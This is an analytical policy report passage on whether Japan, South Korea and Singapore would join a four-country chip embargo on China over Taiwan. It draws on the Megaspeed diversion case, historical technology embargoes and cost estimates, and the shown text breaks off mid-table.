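*Avoiding Entanglement* (Mingey, Gormley and Wright, 2024), a joint study by the Atlantic Council and Rhodium Group, examined how South Korea, Brazil and Indonesia might respond to a Taiwan crisis. It drew on each country's trade, investment and past use of sanctions, and on interviews with officials and experts. It considered two levels of escalation, both short of war between China and the United States. At the moderate level, the United States or the G7 would impose at most limited sanctions on China. At the high level, the G7 would block China's largest banks and ban some trade.

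The researchers expect that at the moderate level South Korea would comply with American measures on paper while negotiating exemptions for its main industries. At the high level, it would accept fewer exemptions and might pass some of its own controls on dual-use goods. In both cases it would rather follow other governments' rules than adopt a law aimed at China.

Their reasons are partly economic. About 20 percent of South Korea's exports went to China in 2023, and chips were the most important part of the trade between the two countries. Another reason is China's response after South Korea agreed in 2016 to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system. China cut tourism and organised boycotts of South Korean goods. The Bank of Korea estimated that this reduced South Korea's growth by as much as 0.4 percentage points, and the retailer Lotte reported $1 billion in lost sales. Mingey and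 colleagues think China would again target tourism and consumer goods, because it would hurt itself more by cutting off trade in chips.

South Korea's past behaviour supports the researchers' forecast. It did little after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but joined wide-ranging financial sanctions after the full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It has complied with American chip controls while asking for exemptions. However, the researchers were writing when Yoon Suk Yeol was president. He was more willing than his predecessors to use economic measures, and they warned that later governments might be more cautious. They also described the exemption for South Korean chipmakers as indefinite, but it lasted only until the end of 2025.

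The study treats Japan as one of the G7 countries imposing sanctions, so it has no chapter on Japan. An earlier study in the series, the Atlantic Council's *Retaliation and Resilience* (2024), covers China's response to the G7. Both studies use the same scenarios, in which China retaliates mainly against the United States at the moderate level and against the whole G7 only at the high level. China's treatment of Japan since November 2025 suggests that this assumption was too optimistic, because Japan had imposed no sanctions over Taiwan and its prime minister had only described what might happen.

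### How the two countries compare

| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Most useful contribution | Chipmaking machines and photoresist | High-bandwidth memory and Samsung's foundry |
| Main losses from joining | Toolmakers' sales and supplies of Chinese minerals | Memory plants in China and a large export market |
| Main security worry | Nearby islands, sea routes and attacks on US bases | North Korea |
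| Public position on Taiwan | A blockade could threaten Japan's survival | Supports peace in the strait, with no promise to act |
| US rules on its chip machines | Exempt from some licence requirements | Not exempt |
| Most likely problem | A slow decision | Requests for exemptions |

The difference in US rules could suit South Korea's government. If Washington refused licences for machines and advanced chips, South Korean companies would have to comply, and officials in Seoul could tell China that they had no choice. China might not believe them, but the government would avoid a public vote on an anti-China law. South Korea would still need its own order to stop exports of goods that US rules don't cover, such as some ordinary memory chips and spare parts.

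### Would they follow Washington in a war?

Japan and South Korea are most likely to join if the United States is fighting China. American forces would depend on bases in Japan, and a Japanese government that allowed attacks on Chinese ships from its territory would have little reason to keep sending chemicals to Chinese fabs. South Korea depends on American troops for protection against North Korea. The war would also disrupt shipping and finance so badly that both countries would lose much of their trade with China anyway. Mingey and colleagues make a similar argument about severe sanctions, which they expect would lead most G20 countries to comply because they would lose less that way than by refusing.

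Japan and South Korea are more likely to delay or take part only partially if nobody has fired a shot. China could call a blockade a customs inspection, or say that it was responding to a provocation by Taiwan. The second claim might be especially effective, because the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) found that governments rapidly lose interest in sanctions if they think Taiwan started the crisis. Japan's cabinet might spend weeks debating whether the situation threatened the country's survival, while South Korea waited to see what Japan and the Europeans did.

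In *Choking on Export Controls?*, Kilcrease (2025) calls the existing agreement on chip controls between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands a political success, but points out that Japan never matched every American measure. For example, it did not stop its citizens from working in advanced Chinese fabs. Japan made that decision in peacetime and might go further in a war, especially if it had written the rules beforehand.

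A Japanese delay would harm the embargo more than South Korean reluctance. The United States already restricts South Korea's most important product, high-bandwidth memory, while China could use a Japanese delay to stock up on photoresist and machine parts. South Korea's request to protect its plants in China would also affect Japan, because those plants use Japanese chemicals. If the governments exempted the plants in Xi'an and Wuxi, Japan would have to keep shipping photoresist to China, probably only a few weeks' supply at a time in case Chinese officials seized it.

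## What would Singapore do?

Singapore would probably not declare an embargo on China, but it might help the United States enforce one. Its government refuses to take sides between the two countries and does not enforce other countries' export controls. But it prosecutes companies that lie about where they are sending goods, and it is working with the United States on a way for the US to enforce its own chip controls. This help would matter most for AI chips, because many of the companies that buy them for Asian data centres are in Singapore.

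### Ties to both powers

Singapore has no defence treaty with the United States, but according to *Threading the Needle* (Liow, 2026), American officials often describe the security relationship as more substantial than those with some formal allies. American forces use Singapore's air and naval bases, and the two governments exchange intelligence. Nearly 6,000 American companies operate in Singapore, and American investment there is larger than in China, Japan and South Korea combined.

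China has been Singapore's largest trading partner since 2013 and has shown before how it can apply pressure. In November 2016 it impounded Singaporean military vehicles returning from exercises in Taiwan. It officially cited a customs violation, but many observers linked the seizure to Singapore's calls to respect international law after a tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea. An embargo would force Singapore to choose between China and the United States. Liow argues that a small country has to be useful to both powers so that neither wants to make it choose.

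Singapore makes chips and chipmaking tools, but its role as an intermediary matters more to an embargo. More than half of the goods it exports are re-exports, which arrive from one country and leave for another with little or no processing. Many multinational companies also manage their Asian business from Singapore, and its data centres rent computing power to customers across the region.

### Billed in Singapore, shipped elsewhere

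Singapore is a much smaller market for AI chips than sales figures suggest. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for about $23.7 billion, or 18 percent of its revenue. But according to its annual report, shipments to Singapore were less than 2 percent of revenue, or at most $2.6 billion. Nvidia therefore billed at least $21 billion worth of goods to Singapore but shipped them elsewhere.

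Suppose a cloud company with its regional headquarters in Singapore orders servers from a factory in Taiwan for its data centre in Malaysia. The seller bills the Singapore office and records the sale as Singaporean, but the servers go straight to Malaysia. This is ordinary business, so the gap between Nvidia's two figures is not evidence of smuggling.

Singapore would find it harder to enforce the embargo on servers that don't pass through its port. Its customs officers can open a crate that does, but to check servers shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, officials would need the buyer's contracts and bank records, and help from the Malaysian government.

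### Policy on other countries' controls

Singapore does not enforce export controls that another country imposes unilaterally, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). It does expect companies to take those controls into account, and it does not condone fraud or dishonesty to get around them.

In practice, the government acts when a company breaks Singapore's own laws. If a trader declares that servers will stay in Malaysia and then sends them to China, the false declaration can be a crime in Singapore. If the trader declares the real destination, it may have broken only American law, unless the goods are on Singapore's control list. Under this policy, Singapore could punish a company for breaking the embargo more easily if the company had lied about it.

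Singapore also enforces United Nations Security Council sanctions, but China could veto any against itself. Singapore would therefore have to act without the UN, as it did in March 2022 when it added financial sanctions to its export ban on Russia (Law360, 2023). In November 2025 it imposed financial sanctions and entry bans on four Israeli settlers over violence against Palestinians (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore imposes sanctions against Israeli settlers*, 2025).

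These measures were narrow. Those against Russia covered particular banks and types of goods, and left most other trade alone. Russia was also a minor trading partner. Singapore's leaders defended the sanctions on principle, because a large country had invaded a smaller sovereign one. They would find it harder to make that argument for Taiwan, since Singapore has a one-China policy and opposes Taiwanese independence.

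### The CNAS study

The most relevant research is CNAS's *Whither the Coalition?* (August 2026), which examines whether Singapore, India and Germany would join American-led sanctions on China in a Taiwan crisis. It draws on interviews with people from each country, visits to Singapore, Berlin and Brussels, and roundtables in Washington and with participants in New Delhi. It uses three scenarios to find the point at which each country might act.

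| Scenario | What China does | Effects outside Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger "gray-zone" pressure | Much larger military drills, more cyberattacks or wider economic coercion | None |
| Short conflict | A missile barrage, the seizure of an outlying island or a brief embargo on Taiwan's trade | Some short-term costs |
| Long conflict | A full invasion and months of fighting with the United States and its allies | Allied military losses and a prolonged war |

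The researchers concluded that Singapore would mainly try to stay out of any sanctions coalition. They think that it is unlikely to copy American sanctions, but that asking it to help enforce them would be more realistic, and that this help would be valuable because so much trade and finance passes through Singapore.

Singapore's choice would depend heavily on Washington. CNAS expects that even after open Chinese military action, all three countries would find it extremely hard to support severe sanctions unless the United States led the effort, partly because sanctions would seem futile without the American economy behind them. The people the researchers consulted in each country deeply doubted the Trump administration's commitment to Taiwan. Singapore would also be less willing to help if it blamed Taiwan for the crisis, and the researchers advise American diplomats not to describe the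 crisis to Singapore as a contest between the United States and China.

The research covered sanctions in general, including severe ones on major Chinese banks. A chip embargo would cost Singapore much less than those, so the government might be somewhat more willing to help with one.

A preplanned embargo would require Singapore to sign up before an attack, and the idea of sanctions before an attack was poorly received in all three countries. China could punish Singapore just for signing, even though Singapore would not have to stop any exports until the embargo was triggered. Singapore would therefore want to keep its part vague or secret. Yet earlier CNAS work found that sanctions deter much less if governments have not built a clear consensus well before a conflict. The other three governments therefore probably couldn't count on Singapore to help deter China, even if they could count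 on some help after an attack.

Companies in Singapore might comply more fully than the government asked them to. A bank that handled payments for a banned shipment could lose access to US dollars, which would hurt it far more than losing a chip dealer as a customer. The researchers think Washington would need to enforce its sanctions aggressively for this threat to work.

### Diversion cases

Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud by false representation over server purchases. Each offence carries a prison term of up to 20 years. In March 2025, prosecutors said the first case, against three men, involved about $390 million. The Ministry of Home Affairs reported no convictions in its November 2026 statement.

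In a much larger case, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through its subsidiaries in the region, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026). That is more than the value of all the chipmaking equipment China imported from Singapore in 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

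Singapore's police and customs service began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025, four months before they learned that American officials were interested in Megaspeed too. The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. Police wanted to know whether someone had then sent them to another country, contrary to what the companies had declared.

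The investigation of Megaspeed and six people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. Police did not find enough evidence that the company's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations, but they gave her a stern warning for providing information she knew to be inaccurate and barred her from returning to Singapore.

The United States has acted faster than Singapore. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). It also listed six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. American officials can list a company if they see a risk of diversion, whereas Singapore's prosecutors have to prove a crime.

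Some of the business may have been legal at the time, because Chinese companies could still rent chips in data centres abroad. How serious the case is therefore depends on whether the chips themselves went to China. At Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, officials found unused server racks without their processors, which suggests that nobody ever installed the chips there.

After 21 months, Singapore was still trying to establish who had ended up with the chips that Megaspeed bought. American organizations caused part of the delay. Singapore's police asked Supermicro, an American server supplier, for information and got only limited cooperation. They then asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help several times, but received little. During an embargo, investigators would need this kind of information within days, because the servers could be in China by the end of the week.

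### The November 2026 rule

Singapore responded cautiously to the November rule, which requires most companies to get an American licence to bring advanced chips into the country. Within hours, two ministries said they were studying the details and discussing with American officials how Singapore companies could keep "trusted access" to the chips. In *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, Garekar (2026) expects a two-tier market that favours exempt American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google over local ones. All data centres would have to check whether Chinese companies ultimately owned their customers.

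On 24 November Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated that Singapore does not enforce American controls, but said it did not want companies to use it to evade them. He said the two governments were trying to "work out a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong Pei Ting, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, 2026). He also offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore were using the chips. A week later Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation (AsiaOne, *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres*, 2026).

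Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said there was still a strong basis for cooperation with Washington in many areas (Ng, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, 2026). But the United States has proposed a 20 percent tariff on Singapore's exports (CNA, *Why is the US taking aim at Singapore's economic policies*, 2026). It has also warned that it could restrict trade more broadly with countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rules. Chen (*Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, 2026) argues that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone on high-end chips, even at the expense of allies and partners. This pressure may persuade Singapore to allow more checks, but it also gives ministers less reason to take a political risk for the United States in a Taiwan crisis.

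### What partial cooperation would be worth

Singapore could help in several ways without joining the embargo. The likelihoods in the table are rough judgements based on Singapore's past policy and the CNAS study.

| Singapore's choice | What it would do | What it would add to American law | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Leave compliance to companies | Nothing | Plausible if China stops short of open conflict |
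| Help with enforcement | Share customs and company records, allow American checks and prosecute fraud | Faster detection of diverted AI chips | The most likely choice in a serious crisis |
| A narrow order of its own | Ban exports of some listed goods to China, as it did for Russia | Power to stop goods from any country in its port | Possible in a long war |
| A full embargo | Match the other three governments | An end to sales of mature chips and other goods outside American control | Unlikely |

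Singapore's neutrality would do little damage to the embargo on chipmaking machines, since American law already covers much of the equipment that Singapore exports. For AI chips, Singapore's help could be useful, though probably not decisive. Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally in 2025. If companies in Singapore handled a quarter of them and better checks stopped half of that share (both fractions are invented), China would lose 60,000 a year, or an eighth of its smuggled supply. In the earlier three-year example with smuggling, this would cut China's total at the end of 2029 from 4.6 million to about 4.4 million.

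Even that could be too high, because some smugglers would set up new companies in other countries. Singapore's checks would work better if its neighbours made similar ones. Malaysia is already investigating whether companies re-exported chips they had imported, and Thailand's vice-minister for commerce has promised to look more closely at data centres, Ang reports.

Washington would also want other things from Singapore in a war, above all the use of its bases. The CNAS researchers point out that military help may be worth more than sanctions, and Singapore might grant one request to refuse the other. The inspection arrangement the two governments are negotiating could avoid some of this bargaining. If American officials were already checking servers in Singapore before a crisis, Singapore's cabinet would only have to let them continue, which would be much easier than announcing an embargo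 on its largest trading partner.

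## What do earlier technology embargoes show?

Earlier technology embargoes hurt most when they began suddenly and the target could not buy elsewhere. Over the following years, the targets usually recovered by smuggling, finding other suppliers or making the goods themselves. No past case closely matches a four-country embargo on China. The nearest is the American action against China's chip factories in October 2022, because Japan and the Netherlands took more than nine months to follow, and trade data show what China bought in the meantime.

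### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. Members met in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods, such as computers, telecoms equipment and metalworking machines. CoCom was not based on a treaty, but it lasted until 1994.

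CoCom offers little evidence of how fast an embargo works, because the Soviet Union had never depended on Western technology the way China's fabs do. It is better evidence of how controls change over decades. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, Texas National Security Review, 2025) finds that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its control list was short. In the 1970s, as relations with Moscow improved, its members granted thousands of exceptions a year. One allowed an American company to sell grinding machines for precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviets improve their missile guidance.

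The Soviets also stole a great deal of foreign technology. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB agents were trying to obtain it. The US Defense Department calculated that these efforts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

In the best-known violation of CoCom's export controls, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom didn't restrict.

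The allies also grew less willing to follow Washington. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown, 2023) explains that they depended on American aid in CoCom's early years, but by the 1980s Europe and Japan had leading technology companies of their own and wanted a shorter list of restricted exports. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the American order and fulfil their contracts.

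Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom broadly worked, despite poor enforcement. Lind and Mastanduno are more doubtful, because they think the Soviet economy did more than the controls to hold back Soviet technology. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and introducing a new process could make them miss one. Soviet organisations also competed for the technology that got past the controls. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to obtain the same IBM computer.

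China faced a tougher version of these controls during the Korean War, when the allies created a separate committee called ChinCom. ChinCom is the closest Cold War parallel to an embargo triggered by a Chinese attack. But the allies folded it into CoCom in 1957, only four years after the fighting stopped, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*.

### Would controls on China be harder to maintain?

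Lind and Mastanduno expect controls on China to be harder to maintain than CoCom was, for three reasons. First, the suppliers disagree about the threat. CoCom's members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, whereas the Netherlands faces no direct threat from China, and South Korea worries about provoking it.

China is also a much more important customer than the Soviet Union and its allies were. Trade with them made up at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade. China is the largest trading partner of Japan and South Korea, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals.

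Their third reason is that CoCom's decisions applied to all members at the same time, while Washington now negotiates with one government after another. Chinese companies can therefore stock up after the American announcement, before the allies' rules take effect. A preplanned embargo would be designed to fix this problem, but it would not address the other two.

Chinese companies are also much better than Soviet ones were at using the technology they get. Lind and Mastanduno point to solar panels and batteries, where Chinese firms learned from foreign technology and came to dominate the world markets.

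On the other hand, a few companies control much of the technology that China needs. Lind and Mastanduno say that the allies also held most of the advanced technology in CoCom's time, but chipmaking is arguably even more concentrated. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that, as The Economist put it, anyone could buy "at a thousand different places". Today five companies have 80 to 85 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Governments can monitor so few sellers far more easily than all the shops that sold personal computers. The advantage is smaller for finished chips, because companies sell millions of them and they are small enough to smuggle in a shoebox.

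### Japan's restrictions on South Korea

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced tighter controls on three materials that South Korean chipmakers needed. From 4 July, exporters had to get a separate licence for each sale. Japan said that South Korea had not done enough to stop the resale of sensitive goods. News reports linked the decision to South Korean court rulings on forced labour during the Second World War.

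*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) estimated the effect of the controls by comparing these exports with Japan's sales of other chemicals and its sales to other countries.

| Material | Japan's share of South Korean imports in 2018 | What happened after July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride, for etching and cleaning | 32% | Japanese exports to South Korea fell by 97% in the first quarter of the controls |
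| Photoresist | 88% | Little change overall, but imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold in value |
| Fluorinated polyimide, a heat-resistant plastic | 21% | No visible effect |

South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride barely changed when it lost its Japanese supply, because its companies bought more from the United States and Taiwan. ETNews, a South Korean technology newspaper, reports that they also turned to Chinese suppliers.

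The small effect on photoresist is weaker evidence than it looks. Japan restricted only the resist used with EUV machines, which made up less than 1 percent of the trade category by weight. The value of South Korea's imports from Belgium rose mostly because the price per kilogram rose, which suggests that South Korea had begun to buy the expensive EUV type there. Samsung reportedly bought it from a joint venture between a Belgian research centre and Japan's JSR, so Japanese technology still reached South Korea, but from a factory outside Japan.

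The dispute between Japan and South Korea shows that Japan can stop exports of a chemical very quickly. Makioka and Zhang also found that South Korea's imports of Dutch and German chipmaking machines almost stopped for one quarter, possibly because buyers were unsure whether they could get the chemicals to run them. However, the memory chip market was also weak at the time.

China would find these materials harder to replace than South Korea did. The embargo would cover the American supplier, and a war might stop supplies from Taiwan. China could still buy from the Belgian factory unless Japan persuaded JSR to stop those sales too.

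Japan and South Korea later reconciled. Japan restored South Korea's trusted status on 21 July 2023, according to Nagasaki University's *METI announces amendment of Export Control Law* (2023). Japan's new controls on chipmaking machines took effect two days later.

### Fujian Jinhua, Huawei and YMTC

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory company with a new factory that cost about $6 billion, collapsed the fastest. The US government put Jinhua on the Entity List on 30 October 2018. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) argued that the factory's output would threaten American suppliers of memory for military systems. Prosecutors also accused Jinhua of stealing trade secrets from Micron.

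Jinhua was within months of full production, according to a Bloomberg story republished by Air Freight News. DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua* notes that the company bought most of its equipment from the three largest American toolmakers. It also relied on about 300 engineers from Taiwan's UMC. UMC suspended the partnership, and within about three months more than 200 of the engineers had gone home. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported in early 2019 that production would stop by March because imported materials were running out.

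The ban therefore took about five months to stop the factory. Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in U.S. Criminal Trade Secrets Case* (2024) reports that an American judge cleared Jinhua, also known as JHICC, of the criminal charges in 2024. The company is working again. Its collapse is a good guide to what might happen to China's newest fabs under an embargo, but not to what might happen to SMIC, because SMIC has had two decades to train its own engineers.

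Huawei had more time to prepare. The United States put it on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could keep making its chips until Washington extended the foreign direct product rule in 2020. That gave Huawei about 16 months to build up stocks before deliveries ended in September 2020. It then built 5G base stations with 28 nm chips instead of 7 nm ones, wrote its own phone operating system and sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor. It has also invested in more than 60 Chinese chip companies since 2019. Huawei went almost three years without a new advanced phone processor, but it survived the American measures that newspapers had called a "lethal blow".

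The Chinese memory chipmaker YMTC could no longer buy American chipmaking machines after the United States added it to the Entity List in December 2022. It kept producing chips because it already had a working factory and could still buy machines from Tokyo Electron and ASML. A four-country embargo would have cut off Tokyo Electron's machines too, so YMTC's survival only shows what a company can do when it can still buy some foreign machines.

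Restrictions on named companies also left other Chinese firms free to buy, a gap that a ban on all of China would close. Lam's sales to listed companies fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, but its sales to Chinese firms that Washington did not list until later rose by about $2 billion, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee did not claim that these sales were illegal.

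The US government itself approved many sales to listed companies. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates, and officials approved 110 and refused 22. In a separate case, the Bureau of Industry and Security found that Applied Materials had sent, or tried to send, about $126 million of equipment to SMIC through South Korea without a licence after SMIC was listed.

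### The months after October 2022

When the United States restricted chipmaking machines for all of China on 7 October 2022, it had consulted its allies but had no agreement with them. According to CSIS, it acted alone partly because Chinese companies were already buying machines as fast as they could, and partly to show that it would bear costs before asking others to. Acting alone risked prompting Japanese and Dutch companies to develop replacements for the American machines. Previously, they had little reason to spend billions competing with American firms, but a Chinese market without those firms might have made it worthwhile.

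Japan and the Netherlands agreed to join the United States in late January 2023, and both governments announced their plans in March. Japan's rules took effect on 23 July, almost six months after it had agreed to act and 289 days after the United States started. The Dutch rules followed in September.

Japan's rules cover 23 types of equipment. The counts come from the IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024).

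| Type of equipment | Items |
|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 |
| Lithography | 4 |
| Cleaning | 3 |
| Etching | 3 |
| Annealing (heating the wafer to change its properties) | 1 |
| Mask inspection | 1 |

Japan's rules do not mention China and apply to every destination, with easier licensing for 42 friendly countries and territories. This reduced the risk of Chinese retaliation. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* finds that the rules align with the American controls. But they leave out photoresist, and Lind and Mastanduno report that Japan resisted when the United States asked it to restrict chemicals.

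China had months of warning, but the import figures give a mixed picture of how it used them.

| China's equipment imports | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equipment, June and July | $2.9 billion | $5.0 billion | About +70% |
| Dutch lithography machines, January to July | $1.6 billion | $2.6 billion | +65% |
| Japanese equipment, January to June | $5.6 billion | $4.8 billion | −13% |
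| All equipment, January to July | $21.6 billion | $18.0 billion | −17% |

The first row comes from Tom's Hardware's *China Imports $5 Billion Worth of Chipmaking Tools*, the second from Shen (2023), the third from Li (2023) and the last from Mobile World Live's *China chipmaking equipment imports soar*. The 2022 figures in the second and third rows follow from the 2023 figures and the reported changes. The first and last rows almost certainly count different goods, because otherwise China's imports would have averaged $3.7 billion a month in early 2022 and then fallen by more than half in June.

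The clearest sign of stockpiling is that China bought about $1 billion more in Dutch lithography machines than in the same months of 2022. Chinese buyers rushed much less for Japanese machines. Imports from Japan rose by 42 percent between May and June 2023, which the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip equipment imports from Japan saw a spike in June* attributes to the coming rules, but they were still lower than in June 2022. A weaker yen explains part of the year-on-year fall in dollar terms. Toolmakers probably also couldn't finish many of the Chinese orders in time.

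The delay may therefore have let China buy an extra $1–2 billion of equipment, or 3 to 6 percent of what it imported in 2022. That is a small share, but much of it was lithography equipment, which China finds hardest to replace.

China gained far more from the equipment the allies chose not to restrict. In the first seven months of 2024, with all three countries' rules in force, it imported $25.9 billion of chipmaking equipment, 44 percent more than a year earlier. When the Dutch government stopped ASML from exporting its best immersion machines to China, Chinese companies nearly tripled their orders for an older model that can also make 7 nm chips. China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. The five largest toolmakers together sold China about $15 billion more in 2024 than in 2022. Some of that equipment went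 to fabs that make mature chips, which the controls were never meant to stop.

This suggests that the main benefit of planning together is agreeing on a common list, and the second is starting on the same day. But the start date would matter more in a full embargo. The 2023 rules left most of the trade legal, so Chinese companies had little reason to rush to buy anything outside the lists. If they expected a full embargo, they would try to stockpile everything it covered before it began.

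Analysts disagree about whether the controls worked. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a paper from IAPS, a Washington think tank that studies AI policy, argues that the controls have significantly set back China's production of AI chips. CSIS, in its study of China's localisation drive, sees limited progress toward setting back that production and a faster Chinese push for self-reliance. Both could be right, since China makes far fewer AI chips than the United States and Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly.

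### Chip sanctions on Russia

Russia is the only case in which all four governments restricted exports to the same country at nearly the same time. Within about two weeks of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore had all announced controls that covered chips or other electronics. American officials had prepared their measures with allies while Russian troops gathered at the border, so the Russian case is also the closest example of a preplanned embargo.

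The controls quickly cut direct sales, but traders in mainland China, Hong Kong and Turkey soon supplied many of the same parts. Ukrainian investigators have kept finding Western chips in Russian missiles and drones. Nobody knows exactly how many chips got through, because smugglers mislabel shipments and a single box can supply many weapons.

Russia also had time to adapt because the wider sanctions came in stages. In *Ukraine-Related Sanctions*, Kuo's interview for The Diplomat, the sanctions researcher Agathe Demarais calls this "sanctions inoculation". Western governments at first disconnected only seven Russian banks from Swift, the international payments network, so companies sent their payments through other banks while Russia built closer links to a Chinese network. She advises governments that sanction China over Taiwan to quickly impose tough measures that China would struggle to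 adapt to.

Governments imposed controls on Russia so quickly that two American export-control specialists, Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, proposed a permanent successor to CoCom. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it, because a formal group would force countries such as South Korea to choose publicly between the United States and China. Russia was a minor customer for most chip companies, so their governments gave up little by joining the controls against it.

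Russia bought chips mainly to use them, while China needs machines and chemicals to make its own. A smuggler can hide a thousand chips in a suitcase, but an immersion lithography machine fills several trucks and needs engineers to install it. An embargo on China would probably leak about as much as the one on Russia for chips, but less for machines.

### Speed, leakage and substitution

| Case | How fast supplies fell | Main leak | What the target used instead |
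|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | No sudden fall | Theft, exceptions and allied violations | Copies of Western designs, often years late |
| Japan and South Korea | Within three months for hydrogen fluoride | A Japanese joint venture in Belgium | American, Taiwanese and Chinese chemicals |
| Fujian Jinhua | About five months | Little | Nothing in time to save production |
| Huawei | 16 months | Stockpiles and front companies | Older chips, then chips from SMIC |
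| YMTC | At once for American machines | Japanese and Dutch machines | More Chinese equipment |
| The 2022–23 controls | At once for American machines, 9 to 11 months for allied ones | Older machines outside the lists | Multiple patterning and Chinese equipment |
| Russia | Within weeks for direct sales | Traders in third countries | Smuggled Western chips and Chinese ones |

Jinhua was the only target that had to stop production. It had no other source for its most important machines, and it lost its foreign engineers before its own staff could run the factory. Most of the other targets had an alternative supplier, usually a large one, within months. South Korea could turn to other allies, YMTC to Japan, and Russia to China.

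China would have no supplier as large as itself to turn to. It would still have the Netherlands for lithography, but almost no other supplier for photoresist and high-bandwidth memory, so an embargo might most resemble the Jinhua case for those two goods.

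## What would it cost, and how could China retaliate?

An embargo would cost chip and tool companies in the four countries more than $100 billion a year in sales to China. A war over Taiwan might cost the world economy a hundred times as much, so estimates that combine the two don't help much in judging the embargo. China could increase the embargo's cost by withholding rare earths, other minerals and cheap chips. That could hurt carmakers within weeks, while the embargo would take months to affect most Chinese fabs.

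### War, blockade and embargo

In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of world output (The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*). Its February 2026 update, which Insurance Journal (2026) republished, puts the first-year cost at $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 percent of world output. The update also models less severe crises.

| | War | Year-long blockade | Higher tension |
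|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Taiwan's chips lost, Chinese exports stopped | Taiwan's chips lost | Little change |
| US trade with China | Ends | 50% tariffs | 25% tariffs |
| US allies' trade with China | 50% tariffs | 25% tariffs | 5% tariffs |
| World output | −9.6% | −5.3% | −0.2% |
| China's output | −11% | −8.9% | −0.6% |
| US output | −6.6% | −3.2% | −0.2% |

The $10.6 trillion war estimate already includes much of what an embargo would cost, so adding the two together would count some of the damage twice. The United States and China stop trading in the war scenario, so an American ban on chip sales would add nothing to the estimate. The model uses tariffs by the allies to represent sanctions and export bans. If an industry loses both its customers and its chips, the model counts only the larger loss.

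The "higher tension" scenario, which is the closest to an embargo imposed while Taiwan's fabs are still working, costs the world about $220 billion in the first year. It models tariffs, which are a crude proxy for a chip embargo, but the comparison suggests that most of the $10.6 trillion comes from the war itself.

Bloomberg's figures could be too high because the model assumes that factories cut output in line with their chip supply, although some would have chips in stock or could redesign their products. The figures could also be too low because the model leaves out Chinese bans on critical minerals, which would be among the most likely responses to an embargo.

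The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby, forecast in a confidential 2022 report that US output would fall 11 percent if Taiwan's chips were cut off, according to TechSpot. That is more than three times Bloomberg's estimate for a blockade, and outsiders can't check why the two differ without access to the report. The forecast is for the United States losing Taiwan's chips, which an embargo on China would not cause.

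### Lost sales and research budgets

American chip companies sold about $77 billion of chips in China in 2024, according to *Decoupling Risks* (2025), a study by ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants chip controls kept to a minimum. The table adds the toolmakers' sales. The figure for Applied Materials' share of revenue is from Asianet Newsable.

| Companies | Yearly sales in China | Share of revenue |
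|---|---|---|
| American chip companies | $77 billion (2024) | 24% |
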